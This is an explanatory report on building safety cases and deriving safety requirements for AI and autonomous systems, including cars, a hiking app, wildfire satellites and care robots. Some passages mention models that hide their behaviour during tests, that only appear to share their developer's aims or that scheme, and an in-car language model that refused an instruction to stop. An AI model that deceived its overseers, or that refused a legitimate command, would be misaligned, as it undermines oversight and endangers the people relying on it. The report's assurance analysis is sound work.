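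Much of the dispute therefore arises because people want to support different claims. Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability can hold across many uses, but showing that the model is acceptably safe for hospital medicine lists requires studying hospitals. Habli and colleagues suggest not calling capabilities safe or unsafe. They would have developers ensure that models do not hide their behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, and then assess the safety risk as soon as someone decides how to use the model.

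Even a claim that a model lacks an ability depends on some context. Barrett and colleagues record the objection that software tools, memory and accumulated information might give an agent abilities that the model did not show in tests. Habli and colleagues point out that a model that explains how to make a weapon leads to harm only if someone has the intention and the materials to act on the explanation. The developer has to make assumptions about such people and should state them in the safety case.

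### A case for the model's whole life

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise frontier safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. In their view, these cases argue that a model is safe because tests before release found no problem serious enough to stop it. Aircraft engineers rely on tests too, but also on the decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

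They propose following each hazardous event through development, deployment and use. Their example begins with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then considers two events, one in which the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one in which it only appears to share its developer's aims. For each event, the developer sets out the controls it used during training, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

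For weapons, the developer would first record that the training data contain relevant knowledge and are too large for all of it to be removed. It could then train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer would add another technique to reduce the remaining risk. Someone responsible for the risk would then decide whether to accept what was left, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

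Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophe. They ask whether a model sometimes pursuing the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. The hospital would be concerned about much smaller harms. However, their own example starts from a claim about catastrophic impact and does not specify a use, so it improves the evidence for a broad claim but does not show whether the hospital's medicine lists are safe. The example is also only an illustration, which they have not yet tried on a real model.

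### A language model behind the wheel

A second proposal starts with the companies that build general-purpose models into dangerous products. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) uses the BIG argument to set out upstream and downstream considerations for companies that rely on a closed model, whose inner workings they can't examine. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to cars.

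They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's speech, passes the text to a language model and converts the answer into a command that controls the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to it in a sandbox cut off from real traffic, ten each about motorways, junctions and parking. The four language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

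Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, but some that do better on other tasks took many seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 3 metres in 0.1 seconds and 150 metres in five seconds, so a delay that a chatbot user would hardly mind could cause a crash. One model also refused an instruction to stop. Developers sometimes accept excessive refusals in a chatbot because they are mainly an annoyance and the same caution makes models harder to misuse, but in a moving car it could kill someone.

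Feakins and colleagues then sketch a safety argument about delayed steering, with one branch for slow answers and another for answers that don't match what people want. The argument requires the car maker to justify its choice of model, test that model in the vehicle and add safeguards around it. They mark several parts as incomplete because neither existing standards nor their own tests supply the evidence. The experiment was small and was designed to show that such failures exist, so it can't show how often they would happen on the road. It does show that a car maker can't reuse a chatbot's test results without checking which properties matter in a car.

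These proposals provide only limited independent support for one another, because Habli co-wrote both of them, the BIG argument and the work on upstream and downstream safety, and most of the other authors also work at the University of York.

### What developers have to say about use

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires less than a safety case does. It is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. In its documentation form, developers list either the model's intended uses or the uses they restrict or prohibit. They also list the types of AI system that customers can build the model into, or the types that customers should avoid.

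The code sets further requirements for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their developers must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. A developer therefore has to consider use, but can describe it broadly. A hospital that reads "translation, programming and customer support" can infer that nobody designed the model with medicine lists in mind. If the description included "clinical decision support", the hospital still wouldn't know how often the model leaves out a medicine.

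### What deployers lack without a component safety case

A company that buys a part for a railway signal or a car's brakes can often get a safety justification that states the conditions under which the part is safe. Barrett and colleagues found that developers of frontier AI offer their customers no equivalent. The researchers call this "a major structural problem" for a technology with millions of downstream deployers.

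The closest match available to RobotCorp was a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming inside Google. RobotCorp could not adopt it unchanged because the case assumed Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. The case also dealt with severe harm, which its reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, or 100 times RobotCorp's limit for financial loss. Both its authors and its reviewers had also found objections that remained unresolved.

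Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply three things with a model:

- the conditions under which the developer's safety claim holds, and what the customer must do to meet them
- the known ways in which the model fails or someone could attack it, with an analysis of how reliable it is
- the results of capability tests, tied to an identified configuration so that customers can tell when a change makes them out of date

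A developer would not have to foresee every customer's use. It could state, for example, that its results apply to English text under a certain length, and leave each customer to show that their own use fits. Customers would still have to do their own downstream analysis, because a list of general weaknesses doesn't show which ones could injure a patient.

Without this information, companies have to rely on measures they control themselves. Feakins and colleagues list choosing the model carefully, monitoring it in use and giving it written instructions on how to behave. They warn that training a model further, even on data that seem harmless, can have unintended effects. The hospital could also test the model on its own records. If it checked 3,000 medicine lists and found no omissions, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000, as long as future patients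 resembled those in the test. If the developer then replaced the model with a new version, the hospital would have to repeat the test or find good reason to believe the old result still applied.

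## How are the possible impacts found and turned into safety requirements?

Safety engineers usually derive requirements in a fixed order: they identify who is affected, what those people value, what they could lose, which conditions could lead to that loss, and what the system must do to avoid those conditions. For example, if a model leaves an item out of 1 in 1,000 medicine lists, that error rate alone may not be enough for a hospital to decide what to require of the developer. The hospital first has to work out which omissions could injure a patient, and then write a requirement that would prevent them.

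### From a value to a requirement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying possible harms and deriving safety requirements from them. Engineers mainly use it for aircraft and other systems that can kill people. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that developers of everyday software with AI in it should use it too, because nobody tried to anticipate many of the "unintended consequences".

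In the first of STPA's four steps, engineers list stakeholders and their values, and turn each value into losses, which are events that a stakeholder wants to avoid. They then identify the hazards that could lead to each loss, and invert each hazard to get a constraint, which is a safety requirement. In the second step, they draw the control structure, which shows the controllers that enforce the constraints and the feedback those controllers receive. A controller can be software, a supervisor, a training course or a law.

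In the third step, the engineers ask what happens if a controller's action is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. In the fourth, they look for possible causes, change the design and repeat the process.

The table shows one chain for an app that recommends hiking trails. The hazard comes from Hong and colleagues' study, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Link in the chain | Example |
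|---|---|
| Stakeholder | A hiker who uses the app |
| Value | Getting home unhurt |
| Loss | The hiker is injured or dies |
| Hazard | The app recommends a trail during hazardous conditions |
| Constraint | The app shall not recommend a trail while an official warning covers it |
| Controller | A check against current warnings before the app shows a trail |
| Unsafe control action | The check runs too early |
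| Loss scenario | The app downloads warnings at 6 a.m., and a storm warning comes out at 9 |

The last two rows show that the app needs a limit on how old its warnings may be, as well as the check. An engineer who stopped at the constraint would probably add only the check and consider the problem solved.

### 1,159 hazards for a hiking app

Hong and colleagues tried the method on a trail recommender modelled on a real assistant inside ChatGPT, which looks up trails in a database and answers questions such as which ones allow dogs. They chose it because it seemed harmless. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to do much of the work of listing stakeholders, values, losses and hazards. It proposed stakeholders from a description of the app, with instructions to look for indirect ones, such as local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. It then suggested values and losses for each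 stakeholder, and hazards for each loss.

The result was a list of 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged similar hazards, reducing the list to 50, with the researchers deciding how finely to separate them.

Hong and colleagues report that the model found hazards they would not have thought of, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, and that the harms ranged from far-fetched to worth addressing. They did not measure the quality of these lists, either by comparing them with a safety engineer's or by counting the hazards that were wrong or missing. Their position paper has one example, so it shows that a language model can produce a long list with little effort, but not whether the list is complete enough for a safety case.

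Some of the published entries are weak. Several losses simply negate a value, turning "accuracy of information" into "inaccuracy of information". An engineer would want to know how the inaccuracy would harm someone, because a wrong opening time and a wrong cliff path cause very different losses. One of the 50 hazards is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard. Another combines ecologically sensitive areas with hazardous conditions, although the first mainly involves harm to wildlife and the second involves harm to hikers.

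A second, independent list would help estimate how many hazards have been missed. Suppose a safety engineer who hadn't seen the model's 50 hazards found 40, and 30 of them were on both lists. The model would have found three-quarters of the engineer's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there would be about 67 in total (50 ÷ 0.75). The two lists together contain 60, so both would have missed about seven. This assumes that the model is as likely to find a hazard the engineer missed as one the engineer found. If they tend to miss the same hazards, the true number is higher.

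### Ranking the hazards

A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,159 hazards would need 193 hours. Assessing only 50 hazards would take a little over eight hours, but the model generated 10 to 15 possible safeguards per hazard at the next step, so there would then be 500 to 750 safeguards to assess.

Hong and colleagues leave developers to judge severity and offer no method for ranking. They pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. They did not pursue the recommendation of trails in hazardous conditions, the only one of their four published examples that could easily kill someone. The three hazards served well enough to demonstrate the method, which was their aim, but a developer could not defend the selection in a safety case.

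A simple improvement is to keep each merged hazard linked to its losses and rank it by the worst of them. Suppose the app makes a million recommendations a month, of which 300,000 suit the user badly, and one recommendation in ten million leads to a death, or about one death every ten months. A developer who ranked hazards by the number of losses or complaints would fix the poor personalisation before the hazard that causes deaths.

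Many organisations score each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so a rare death (5 × 1) can get the same score as a constant nuisance (1 × 5). It's safer to sort hazards by severity first, then by likelihood within each severity level. Engineers can then set aside the lowest-ranked hazards, as long as they record which ones and why.

### Hazards in a system's decisions

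STPA starts from what people could lose. SACE, the guidance for autonomous systems, starts from what the machine decides. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario in three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of its environment, and the decision it makes. One of their examples reads, in effect:

- Operating scenario: the car is approaching a roundabout.
- State of the environment: a cyclist is on the roundabout to the car's right.
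- Decision: the car enters the roundabout.

To find such scenarios, engineers take each decision point and combine the system's options with the actual situation and the system's representation of it. This gives eight cases for the roundabout.

| Is there a cyclist? | Does the car believe there is? | If the car enters | If the car stops and waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It may hit the cyclist | Safe |
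| Yes | No | It may hit the cyclist | Safe, by luck |
| No | Yes | No cyclist to hit | A driver behind may run into it |
| No | No | Safe | A driver behind may run into it |

Hawkins and colleagues leave the car's belief out of the final scenario because a false belief is only one possible cause of the hazard. An insulin pump, for example, might correctly detect a rise in a patient's blood sugar and still not change the infusion rate. If engineers wrote the hazard as "the pump fails to detect the rise", they would improve the sensor but miss the bad decision.

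The same decision can cause different injuries. In SACE's examples, a collision with a robot might bruise a standing adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make either collision worse by lengthening the braking distance.

Each scenario then needs a requirement on the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which engineers later divide among the brakes, sensors and software. "The car shall not enter while a cyclist is too close" is too vague to test. If the car needs four seconds to clear the cyclist's path and the developer wants two seconds to spare, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h must be at least 30 metres away. An electric bicycle at 25 km/h covers almost 42 metres in those six seconds, so a 30-metre gap would not leave the two-second margin. SACE requires developers to document and validate assumptions such as the cyclist's speed.

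SACE's method suits machines whose danger comes from their decisions. It probably wouldn't reveal that robo-taxis put local drivers out of work, because no single decision by a car causes that. STPA could reveal it if somebody had listed the drivers as stakeholders.

### Two wildfire hazards, four numbers

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of numerical safety requirements. The system uses eight small satellites to photograph the ground, in this case Oregon. A neural network on board looks for fires and sends a short text alert with the location, which is much quicker than sending images for people to examine.

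A safety assessment found two hazards. The emergency services might miss a fire, or they might go to a fire that doesn't exist and be unavailable for a real one. The engineers wrote four requirements to control these hazards, and used NASA's existing fire-alert service, FIRMS, as the standard for comparison.

| Requirement | Hazard | Performance of the existing service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Locate an active wildfire within 200 m of its true position | Missed fire | Accurate to 375 m or 1 km |
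| 2. Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | Missed fire | 3 hours after a satellite sees it; about 51 hours after it starts, at worst |
| 3. Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite captures | Missed fire | Misses 5% |
| 4. Raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | False alert | 52 a month across the United States |

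These requirements apply to the whole alert service, so the engineers next decided which of them the neural network could affect. They did not assign the second to the network because it depends on how often a satellite passes over and how fast the message travels. They rewrote the other three as requirements the network could meet. For example, "within 200 metres" became "less than 6 pixels outside the boundary of the real fire", which they equate to 180 metres.

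The fourth number is flawed because the engineers used a national figure as a guide for Oregon. FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month across the country, of which about 52 are false. If Oregon had a twentieth of all detections, its share of the false ones would be between two and three a month. A service that raised 52 false alarms a month in Oregon would then meet the requirement while sending crews to false alarms 20 times as often as the existing service.

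The test results are also hard to compare with the limit. The network made 921 detections in simulated passes over Oregon, and the engineers checked them by eye. They counted 0, 27 or 96 false detections, depending on how strictly they treated doubtful pixels. They describe the strictest count as marginally missing the limit, although 96 is almost twice the limit of 52. The limit applies to a month, which the test did not cover, and two sets of passes with 27 false detections each would already exceed it. A requirement like this therefore has to define a false alert and specify the area and period, or the developer and the regulator can reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

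### Whom the numbers protect

The first requirement protects people living near the fire and the crews who have to find it. The second mostly benefits people in the fire's path, who need time to leave. The fourth protects people threatened by a different fire, whose crew might otherwise be in the wrong place. It also protects everyone who relies on the operators, because people start to ignore a system that keeps raising false alarms, as the engineers point out.

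The third is an average over all fires, so it doesn't guarantee how well the network will detect fires near any particular community. If a tenth of the fires were on farmland, and the network found 60 per cent of those and 99 per cent of the rest, it would find 95.1 per cent overall and pass. The engineers guard against this by requiring the network to perform well on each type of land, size of fire, level of cloud and season within its scope. But these categories describe the landscape, so none of them identifies a village with only one road out, or a care home whose residents take hours to evacuate.

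The engineers leave out other people when they define the network's scope. The scope excludes night-time, fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres and fires of low intensity. It covers times between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., with gaps, so the network could not be relied on to report a fire that starts at 7 p.m. until at least 12 hours later, although the second requirement allows only three hours. Someone else may well report the fire, since the satellites are not the emergency services' only source, but the network's safety case gives no assurance to people who live near fires that start after dark.

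In testing, the network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. The engineers concluded that the safety case must state that the network is unsuitable for urban areas, which leaves townspeople without its protection. People could also be hurt leaving home because of a false alert, but the requirements mention false alerts only as a waste of firefighting resources.

The safety case for the network would not reveal these gaps, because it explicitly assumes that the wider safety process identified the four requirements correctly. The proof belongs in a separate safety case for the whole system. A reviewer has to read that case as well, and ask who would be hurt if the system exactly met each number in the requirements.

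### What impact assessments record

Hazard analysis tends to begin with the machine and the injuries it could cause. An impact assessment can identify losses that engineers overlook because it begins with people's rights, particular groups and society. Four current schemes have different requirements.

| Scheme | Status | What the assessor records | Use in a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Law, for some deployers | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; groups likely to be affected; risks of harm to them; human oversight; what happens if harm occurs, including complaints | Risk-bearers, their exposure, and safeguards that need evidence |
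| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Voluntary international standard | The system, its data and its setting; interested parties; benefits and harms; foreseeable failures and misuse; measures in response | Context of use, and misuse to include in the hazard analysis |
| MAP function of the NIST risk framework (2023) | Voluntary US framework | Purpose and setting; expected benefits and costs; risks from other companies' components; likelihood and size of impacts on people, groups and society | System boundary, and a first ranking of impacts |
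| HUDERIA (2024) | Non-binding Council of Europe guidance | Risk factors in the setting; the views of affected people; severity and probability of effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law; a plan to reduce them | Severity grades, and evidence that someone consulted the people affected |

In the MAP part of the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organisation establishes the context before it measures or manages any risk. It can use the results to decide whether to go ahead at all. In HUDERIA, severity depends on how grave the effect is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be reversed.

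Only Article 27 creates a legal duty, and it covers only some deployers of high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, these are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applications therefore doesn't have to carry out the assessment, even though recruitment counts as high-risk.

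The duty has been postponed to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Deployers will have to send their results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*.

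In July 2026 the European Union also changed the rules so that a deployer preparing the rights assessment may refer to or copy relevant parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment but warns that deployers could use this option as a shortcut and narrow the assessment to data protection. For example, a bank could describe in detail how it protects applicants' payment records but hardly consider whether its software refuses the wrong people.

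None of the four schemes requires the assessor to write a testable requirement for each harm or to prove that a safeguard works. Both are left to the safety case. Suppose the bank's assessment identifies recent immigrants as a group at risk because they have no credit history in the country. The bank can then follow STPA's chain from loss to hazard to requirement. The loss is that people who could repay a loan don't get one, and the hazard is that the software treats a missing history as a bad one. The requirement could be that the system passes applications from people with no local history to a member of staff instead of rejecting them. The bank can test that with a few hundred sample applications.

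The deployer carries out the Article 27 assessment shortly before using the system, after the provider has already designed it. So if the bank bought its software, it may discover the problem when only the supplier can fix it. A provider would do better to consult likely deployers while it is still writing its requirements.

### Harm that passes through a chain of systems

Each part of an AI product can meet its own requirements while the combination harms someone. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types, "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies all this as a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model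 writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's moment of stress is now treated as a high-priority case, with a formal report on file.

Testing the language model alone would probably show nothing wrong, because its reply suited the crisis described to it. Testing the finished chatbot might reveal the unwanted report but not which part caused it. Neumann and Singh call such a build-up of effects a cascade, and trace it through both the components and the organisations that control them. Usually no single organisation can see the whole chain. The problem is worse when an AI agent chooses its own tools as it works, because the chain may not exist until someone uses the system.

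Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm, but a small calculation shows how a cascade could. Suppose staff send the chatbot 20,000 messages a month that do not indicate a crisis, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Its supplier can truthfully claim that it clears 99 per cent of harmless messages. If a counsellor reads the flagged messages first, the counsellor makes 200 unnecessary checks a month. If the company's server instead automatically files a report for each message the same classifier flags, up to 200 employees a month acquire a record they did not ask for.

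The requirement therefore applies to the whole service, which shall not file a report until a trained person has read the conversation. A report of a real crisis can't wait until office hours, so the requirement also needs a time limit, and the employer has to show that somebody is on duty to meet it. STPA's control structure is useful here because engineers have to draw what each part does with the output of the previous one, including parts that belong to other companies. If they can't inspect a component, they can at least specify what the next one must do when that component is wrong.

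### Severity without an injury

SACE's examples of severity are all physical, ranging from a bruise to a broken bone to a death. There is no such common scale for humiliation, lost privacy or an unjustified mental health record. HUDERIA's three factors help rank such harms. A report that the employee can delete the same day is less severe than one that stays on file for years, and one that only a counsellor can read is less severe than one that reaches the employee's manager. But the factors do not produce a number that can be compared with the severity of a broken arm, and how much of either kind of harm is acceptable depends on whose values count.

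Engineers can often avoid comparing harms on a common scale by writing a rule about the condition that causes the harm. Habli and colleagues describe a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress at home and can also control the curtains, lights and heating. Its designers started from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, such as privacy and dignity, and turned them into rules for the robot's behaviour. One such rule might be that the robot closes the curtains before undressing someone. A tester can check whether the curtains are closed, and nobody has to weigh embarrassment against injury.

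Such rules can conflict. A user who wants daylight may tell the robot to leave the curtains open, in which case protecting privacy conflicts with respecting the user's choice. Habli and colleagues point to a formal language and software tools for encoding and analysing the rules, because people can miss contradictions in a long list. The tools can reveal a conflict, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority.

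For other harms, a developer can limit something countable that contributes to them. SACE includes a requirement that the alarms on an insulin pump "shall not unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive care nurses, but no test could show whether a pump meets that requirement as written. A limit of two false alarms an hour for each pump would be testable, but it would allow 40 an hour on a unit with 20 pumps, or one every 90 seconds. The limit should therefore apply to the false alarms each nurse hears.

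## Whose values decide which risks are acceptable?

Someone has to decide how much risk people should accept from a system before engineers can claim that it is safe enough. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. To show how hard it is to write one, Hawkins and colleagues cite a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. It offered the public three standards for driverless cars:

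- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault
- safer than the average human driver

None of the three won a majority. Hawkins and colleagues also mention a proposal to judge the car in specific scenarios instead of on average, which should help distribute risk fairly. But someone still has to define "fairly", and Hawkins and colleagues refer engineers to PRAISE for such ethical questions.

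PRAISE's test is that no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the system's use. Porter and colleagues take it from the social contract tradition in philosophy, particularly the work of T. M. Scanlon. In Scanlon's version, people look for an arrangement that others with the same aim could also accept, rather than one that only benefits themselves. A taxi driver could reasonably object to losing a livelihood so that other people can travel more cheaply. A demand that nobody ever compete with taxis would be weaker, because passengers could reasonably reject it.

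John Rawls proposed a different method, in which people choose as if behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are or their position in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that an operator and a taxi driver could forget which of them they are. They think it is more realistic to hold both to the shared aim of an acceptable result.

### Filling in the tables

To apply the test, a team fills in three tables covering benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy. For each benefit, the team records its type, its likelihood and its importance to the group that receives it. Risks get similar entries, with severity in place of importance. Benefits and risks both need evidence and continued monitoring because, as the philosopher Hansson writes, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". For example, an operator can't justify a danger to pedestrians by claiming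 an improvement in air quality that nobody has measured.

The third table covers the limits on autonomy described earlier, such as having no way to stop the system, and whether people can consent or opt out. Pedestrians can't give consent every time a robo-taxi passes, so Porter and colleagues would let a trusted regulator consent for them.

The table below combines all three for the imagined robo-taxi service. Its entries are illustrative, and it divides some stakeholder groups more finely than PRAISE does.

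| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most passengers | Cheaper, easier trips | Crashes; records of where they go | Little say over the route | None, if they can stop the car |
| Wheelchair users | None until the cars have ramps | Being hit in the street | Cannot choose the service | An existing inequality grows |
| Pedestrians | Slightly cleaner air | Being hit; loss of privacy | Cannot avoid the cameras | Too little benefit for the risk |
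| Residents on low incomes | Slightly cleaner air | A longer journey to reach affordable transport | Fewer ways to travel | An existing inequality grows |
| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of fares | No say in the change | They bear only risk |
| Operator | Revenue | Financial loss and lawsuits | None | None |

How the team divides the groups can determine the result. If taxi drivers share a row with pedestrians and residents, the row includes a benefit, cleaner air, and no longer shows that the drivers only lose. A reviewer should therefore check whether any row combines people who gain with people who only lose.

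### Removing unfair combinations of roles

The next step draws on Hansson's work on "problematic role combinations", which considers who benefits from a risk and who bears it. Porter and colleagues require that no group bears only risk, that any group bearing risk for minimal benefit is compensated, and that nobody's autonomy is unduly limited. If the team can't meet these conditions by changing the system, its use or its surroundings, they assume that putting the system into service would be unethical.

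The taxi drivers fail the first condition. Suppose 300 of them each lose £10,000 a year, or £3 million in total, and the robo-taxis make 2 million trips a year. A charge of £1.50 a trip would replace the lost income. If a robo-taxi trip is £2 cheaper than an ordinary taxi trip, passengers would still save 50p. If it is only £1 cheaper, the charge would make it more expensive than an ordinary taxi, so some of the money would have to come from the operator's profit. Retraining might cost less, but it would help little for a driver two years from retirement.

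Money is a less obvious remedy for pedestrians, who risk injury, not just lost income. Paying them to accept a risk that the operator could cheaply remove would be hard to defend. The operator could instead reduce the danger by slowing the cars near the station, or increase the benefit by paying for safer crossings.

The team then checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues point out that the service may benefit users as a whole but not disabled users, because it isn't accessible enough. Residents on low incomes may have to go further for affordable travel if existing bus routes are cut. In the example, the operator could fit ramps and the council could guarantee those routes. Neither problem would necessarily appear in a safety record, because losing access to transport is not an injury.

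### Agreeing on what is left

The last step is a discussion between a multidisciplinary team and the affected groups or their trusted representatives. They use reflective equilibrium, a method most closely associated with Rawls, in which people move back and forth between their intuitions about a case, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts. When these conflict, they propose changes. They stop when everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise.

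For example, the group might start from the principle that a safer city justifies some inconvenience. Its members then feel that it is wrong for taxi drivers to pay for everyone else's convenience, and the accounts show that the service could afford to compensate them. They add compensation as a condition. Porter and colleagues suggest several other conditions for the robo-taxis:

- The council publishes air-quality measurements and reconsiders the service if quality falls below an agreed level.
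- The service area is modified to protect vulnerable passengers and pedestrians.
- The developer and operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Residents are consulted again about whether the service is unduly influencing their daily habits.

SACE needs a definition that engineers can test, so the group would have to turn an agreement like "residents accept the service" into criteria, such as no more pedestrian injuries per kilometre than taxis cause now, in any district of the city. PRAISE has no formula for this, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or limits on autonomy. They worked through only this hypothetical service, at a high level, so their work does not show whether real operators and taxi drivers would agree.

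### From values to rules for a dressing robot

The assisted-dressing robot, which has cameras and speech recognition, needs more specific guidance, such as what to do when someone half undressed asks it to open the curtains. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to derive such guidance from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms, using this robot as an example.

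The team first chooses the principles that matter for the task, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. Townsend and colleagues start with seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, which have no fixed order of priority, and add principles from law, professional codes and culture. The team then looks for a "proxy", a practical stand-in for an abstract principle. Assent can stand in for autonomy, for example, because the robot can ask a question and recognise the answer. The team can write rules only about things the robot can detect or do, although it may decide the robot needs a new ability.

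This produces simple rules, which the team checks for conflicts with other principles. It resolves a conflict by adding an exception, then checks the new rule in the same way. The curtain rule develops as follows:

| Version | What the robot does | What the change protects | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opens the curtains when the user asks | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Second | Refuses and explains why if the user is undressed | Privacy | Autonomy, and distress at the refusal |
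| Third | Opens them anyway if the undressed user is highly distressed | Autonomy and psychological health | Privacy |

Written in full, the rule has two "unless" clauses, one inside the other. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces them with "if", "then" and "else" to avoid ambiguity. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. If the user is undressed but not highly distressed, it keeps them closed. Otherwise, it opens them.

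Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and others to negotiate these trade-offs, because the order of the exceptions determines which value takes priority. Users who care more about privacy than daylight might reject the last exception. That exception also depends on the robot recognising severe distress. Suppose a user asks every morning, while undressed, for the curtains to be opened, and the robot mistakes annoyance for severe distress on one morning in 100. It would expose the user to the street three or four times a year while following the rule as written.

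Another of their rules tells the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless it is on the third floor or above. That exception assumes that nobody can see in from a building opposite. It also fits poorly with the first rule. On the fourth floor, the robot could undress someone with the curtains open, but if the curtains were already closed, it would refuse to open them, to protect the person's privacy. Each rule looks sensible alone, but a user would probably notice the inconsistency quickly.

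### When rules collide

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) shows how software detects conflicting rules, using a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if the user is on the floor, but forbids a call for four minutes if the user does not assent.

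If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot has to call within two minutes but is not allowed to call for another three. An automated check detects this conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to respond to the alarm.

A second tool found a worse problem. The robot could never call for help for an unconscious user, who needed it most but couldn't assent. The repaired rule forbids a call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore has to tell whether the user is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

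The first repair also changes the balance between values. After an ordinary fall with no fire, the robot has to respect the user's refusal for only one minute instead of four. An exception for smoke alarms would remove the conflict and keep the four minutes in other cases. Choosing between these repairs is a decision about autonomy and safety, so the users should have a say.

Sometimes people can't agree on the rules. Townsend and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since discussion can reveal where people differ, and they recommend deciding on a policy for disagreements that nobody can resolve. Calinescu and colleagues even consider cancelling the project a good outcome if stakeholders can't agree on what the robot must do, or if the rules require abilities that nobody can build or afford. Few companies would agree after several years of spending, which is a reason to have the discussion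 early.

### Who chooses the values?

PRAISE comes with its main values already chosen. It takes four principles from medical ethics, which are justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting autonomy, and adds transparency to support them. Porter and colleagues found that these cover most of the values in published guidelines for AI. Affected people help to fill in and check the argument, and their comments may lead to changes in the template. A fixed template makes cases easier to compare. It also makes it harder for a developer to leave out a subject such as justice, because readers would notice the empty section.

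*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) gives affected people a larger role. Burr and Leslie extend the safety case to goals such as fairness, sustainability and explainability, and want stakeholders to take part in deliberation throughout a project. They argue that participation is necessary for moral legitimacy and public acceptance, and that it helps to answer the charge of "ethics washing", in which a company uses talk of ethics as cover. They also criticise audits and similar checks for arriving "a moment too late", after the important design choices have been made. Habli and colleagues describe Burr and Leslie's approach as a bottom-up alternative to PRAISE.

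Value-based engineering builds values into the design process. In value sensitive design, an early form, designers consider people whom a technology affects indirectly as well as its users. The standard IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out how an organisation identifies the values at stake, ranks them and turns them into system requirements. The organisation consults stakeholders, but it runs the process and decides what to build.

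The taxi drivers would have a different role in each approach. Under PRAISE, they could show that the service brings them risk but no benefit. Under Burr and Leslie's approach, they could help make secure livelihoods a goal that the argument has to support. A company using value-based engineering might interview them, rank livelihood among the relevant values, and design the service to employ former drivers as remote operators.

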